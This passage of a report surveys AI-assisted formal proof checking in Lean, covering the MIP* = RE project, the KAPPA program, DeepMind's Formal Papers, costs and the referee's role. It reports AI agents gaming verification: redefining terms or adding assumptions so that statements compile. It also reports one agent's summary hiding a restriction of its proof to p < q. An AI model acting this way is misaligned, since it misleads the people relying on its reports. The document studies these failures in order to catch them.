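| A proof that two expressions for an operator are equal | A definition of the operator as the second expression, which made the equality automatic | 29 days |
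| A construction of a measurement with certain properties | A theorem that assumed such a measurement existed | 31 days for one version; another was flagged before it went in |

In the first case, an automated reviewer noted the risk, but the code was added anyway. Lu and colleagues warn that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias towards code that compiles. The reviewer and the prover can therefore make correlated errors about the formal statement, just as they can about a proof.

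Counting unfinished proofs was also misleading. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry` placeholder, yet 114 of the 283 statements the project tracked were not fully formalized. Some agents had turned missing steps into assumptions, which let individual lemmas compile but left those steps for a later lemma to prove. Restoring the proper statements raised the number of placeholders from one to ten before it fell to zero.

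The work also exposed errors in the published proof. One condition required a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, where *m* is the number of variables and *d* a bound on the degree, but the argument needed at least 400*md*. Several error estimates were also wrong, though the main conclusion still held. An author of the original paper then audited the final formal theorem, and the team checked its definitions down to Lean's basic notions. The team also put the theorem and every definition it uses into a single file to make such an audit easier for outsiders.

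### Checking a paper's own proofs

Many theorems have more than one proof, so a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the proof in the paper works. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a program, built for statistics papers, that tests the argument a paper gives, using Claude models in separate roles.

For each numbered result, one agent translates the statement and the steps of its proof into Lean. A second agent compares the translation with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. The program then records a digital fingerprint of the statement so that later changes are visible. Another agent follows the paper's proof step by step. If a step fails, the agent must report the gap instead of finding a way around it. Results the paper cites become named assumptions, which a person still has to check. A suspected error goes into the report only after another agent confirms it, preferably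 with a counterexample that Lean accepts.

She and Wang ran the program on the uncorrected versions of three published papers. In all three, it found the error at the step named in the correction. One paper, about comparing forecasts, claimed that the expected value of a certain quantity was at most 1 no matter when an observer chose to stop. The program built a counterexample from a single coin toss, in which the expected value was 5/4.

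It also reported nine problems that weren't in the corrections, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were missing conditions for edge cases of a definition, but two were theorems that were false as stated. They found no false alarms in these three papers.

To see what the procedure added, they gave the same three papers, with 23 results in all, directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once as an agent with Lean and once as a chat without tools.

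| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results correctly classified | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts fully backed by a Lean theorem that matches the paper | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The agent and the chat also found all three published errors, so an author who only wants a list of likely errors may not need Lean. The methods differ in the evidence they provide. In one case the agent reported proving a theorem about two numbers *p* and *q*, but its code covered only *p* < *q*. Its summary omitted this restriction, so an author would have had to read the code to discover it.

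In this small test, She and Wang knew where the errors were and chose papers that Mathlib could mostly express. The models may also have seen two of the corrections during training. The third correction appeared after their training ended, so it is the best evidence that the program can find an error without remembering it. For that paper, though, She and Wang checked only the results around the known error.

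### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released Lean versions, written by its Gemini 4 model, of a large collection of mathematics and computer science papers. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, counts 27,939 papers. Of these, 1,109 (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The rate is 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science.

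The 1,109 flagged errors are unconfirmed. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* page says that the kernel has checked the proofs, but that the match between the formal and informal statements is experimental and needs human verification. Labels on the entries show that an agent reviewed them and that nobody has contacted the papers' authors, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). If mistranslation led to a false refutation in 2% of the papers checked, about half of the flags would be wrong.

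Some of the flags are specific enough for a specialist to check quickly. A Czech news item by miho, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, describes a flag on a 2025 journal article about ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. The article implies that certain averages approach 1, but in the counterexample their real part stays at one half. Another flag is on a 2026 conference paper that adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful, where the objection is that the new rule already follows from the old ones. In both cases, an author could start by checking whether the counterexample or derivation uses the paper's own definitions.

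### What formal checking costs

Translating a research proof into Lean by hand can take months or years, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. AI has made translation much faster, but the effort required still varies greatly.

| Check | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OSVerify's review of a paper or proof, without Lean | Under a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance | 1 to 5 hours |
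| KAPPA's first check of each published statistics paper | $36 to $65 | 2 to 3 hours |
| A theorem about plasma physics, early 2026 | About $6,300 | 10 days |
| A theorem about the cohomology of sheaves, spring 2026 | About $15,000 | 35 days |
| A second theorem behind MIP\* = RE, later in 2026 | 13.7 billion tokens | 298.5 hours of running time |

The plasma and cohomology figures come from *Clawristotle*, a project page, and cover only the fees for using the models. Newer models would probably do the same work faster.

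KAPPA takes about as long as a thorough review without Lean. It takes less work than a full formalization partly because it can assume the results a paper cites and stop when a proof fails, whereas a full formalization has to prove everything and repair what is broken. KAPPA depends on Mathlib covering the subject. An author in a field with few formal definitions might use most of the budget writing them, and then need a specialist to check them.

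A sensible compromise is to formalize only the lemma most in doubt. Its statement is short, so the author can check the formal version against the paper in an hour or so, and the rest of the paper can get an ordinary review.

### What a human referee adds

Editors usually consider first whether a result matters. Fukui notes that they often ask for quick opinions on this before anyone checks the proof. Lean cannot assess importance, and the most common complaint about the AI reviews at AAAI-26 was how they judged significance. A specialist may know that a problem interests nobody because an easier method already gives what people need. A model can search the literature to check novelty, but a specialist may recognise a theorem that appeared decades ago under another name.

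A referee can also judge whether people will be able to learn from the proof. A proof can be shown to be correct long before people can learn from it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released the proof with a four-page note that didn't contain the argument, and explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around it. When Lean's developers certified the proof, nobody had written it out for human readers.

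Sometimes a referee's most useful contribution is advice on how to check a paper. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a claimed solution to a famous problem about magic squares made of square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the error, since long proofs of this result almost always contain one, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI agents. The last step turned out to depend on a claim the manuscript had never proved.

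### Is proof a social process?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, teaching and using its proof. DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026), prompted by OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. They think a machine-checked proof is a dead end if nobody can read it, and give three reasons.

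Their first and strongest objection is that a formal statement may not capture the problem. Euler's formula says that the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. It fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the total is 0, and mathematicians needed about a century to settle which shapes the formula should cover. The experience with MIP\* = RE also supports the objection. But they also predict that truly interesting theorems will never be formally verified, and the Riemann hypothesis is already a counterexample.

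Their second reason is that the checker is software too. In the summer of 2026, people and AI agents found bugs that let Lean accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the errors. Two proof checkers can therefore miss the same error, just as two models can. But such bugs are rare compared with the errors that models miss, and once someone has fixed a bug, anyone can recheck the old proofs. Several checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

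Third, a proof is useful because people learn from it. A machine-verified proof can convey more than the single bit of information (verified or not) that DeMillo and Lipton attribute to it. The MIP\* = RE project located errors in the published argument, and its agents later proved a sharper version of the theorem. But a student can't learn from either result why the theorem is true.

Fukui agrees that acceptance is social but thinks DeMillo and Lipton put the social part in the wrong place. If Lean checks the steps, people can concentrate on choosing the right statement beforehand and understanding the proof afterwards. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) illustrates this in practice. Agents from the Claude and GPT families found the proofs and reviewed one another's work, and Lean checked nearly all of it. The author chose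 the questions, read and edited the main text, and checked the main formal definitions and statements.

This reply is convincing for a single paper whose author does that work. It is less convincing for hundreds of papers released at once, because even if Lean saves readers from hunting for errors, they still won't have time to understand 722 manuscripts.
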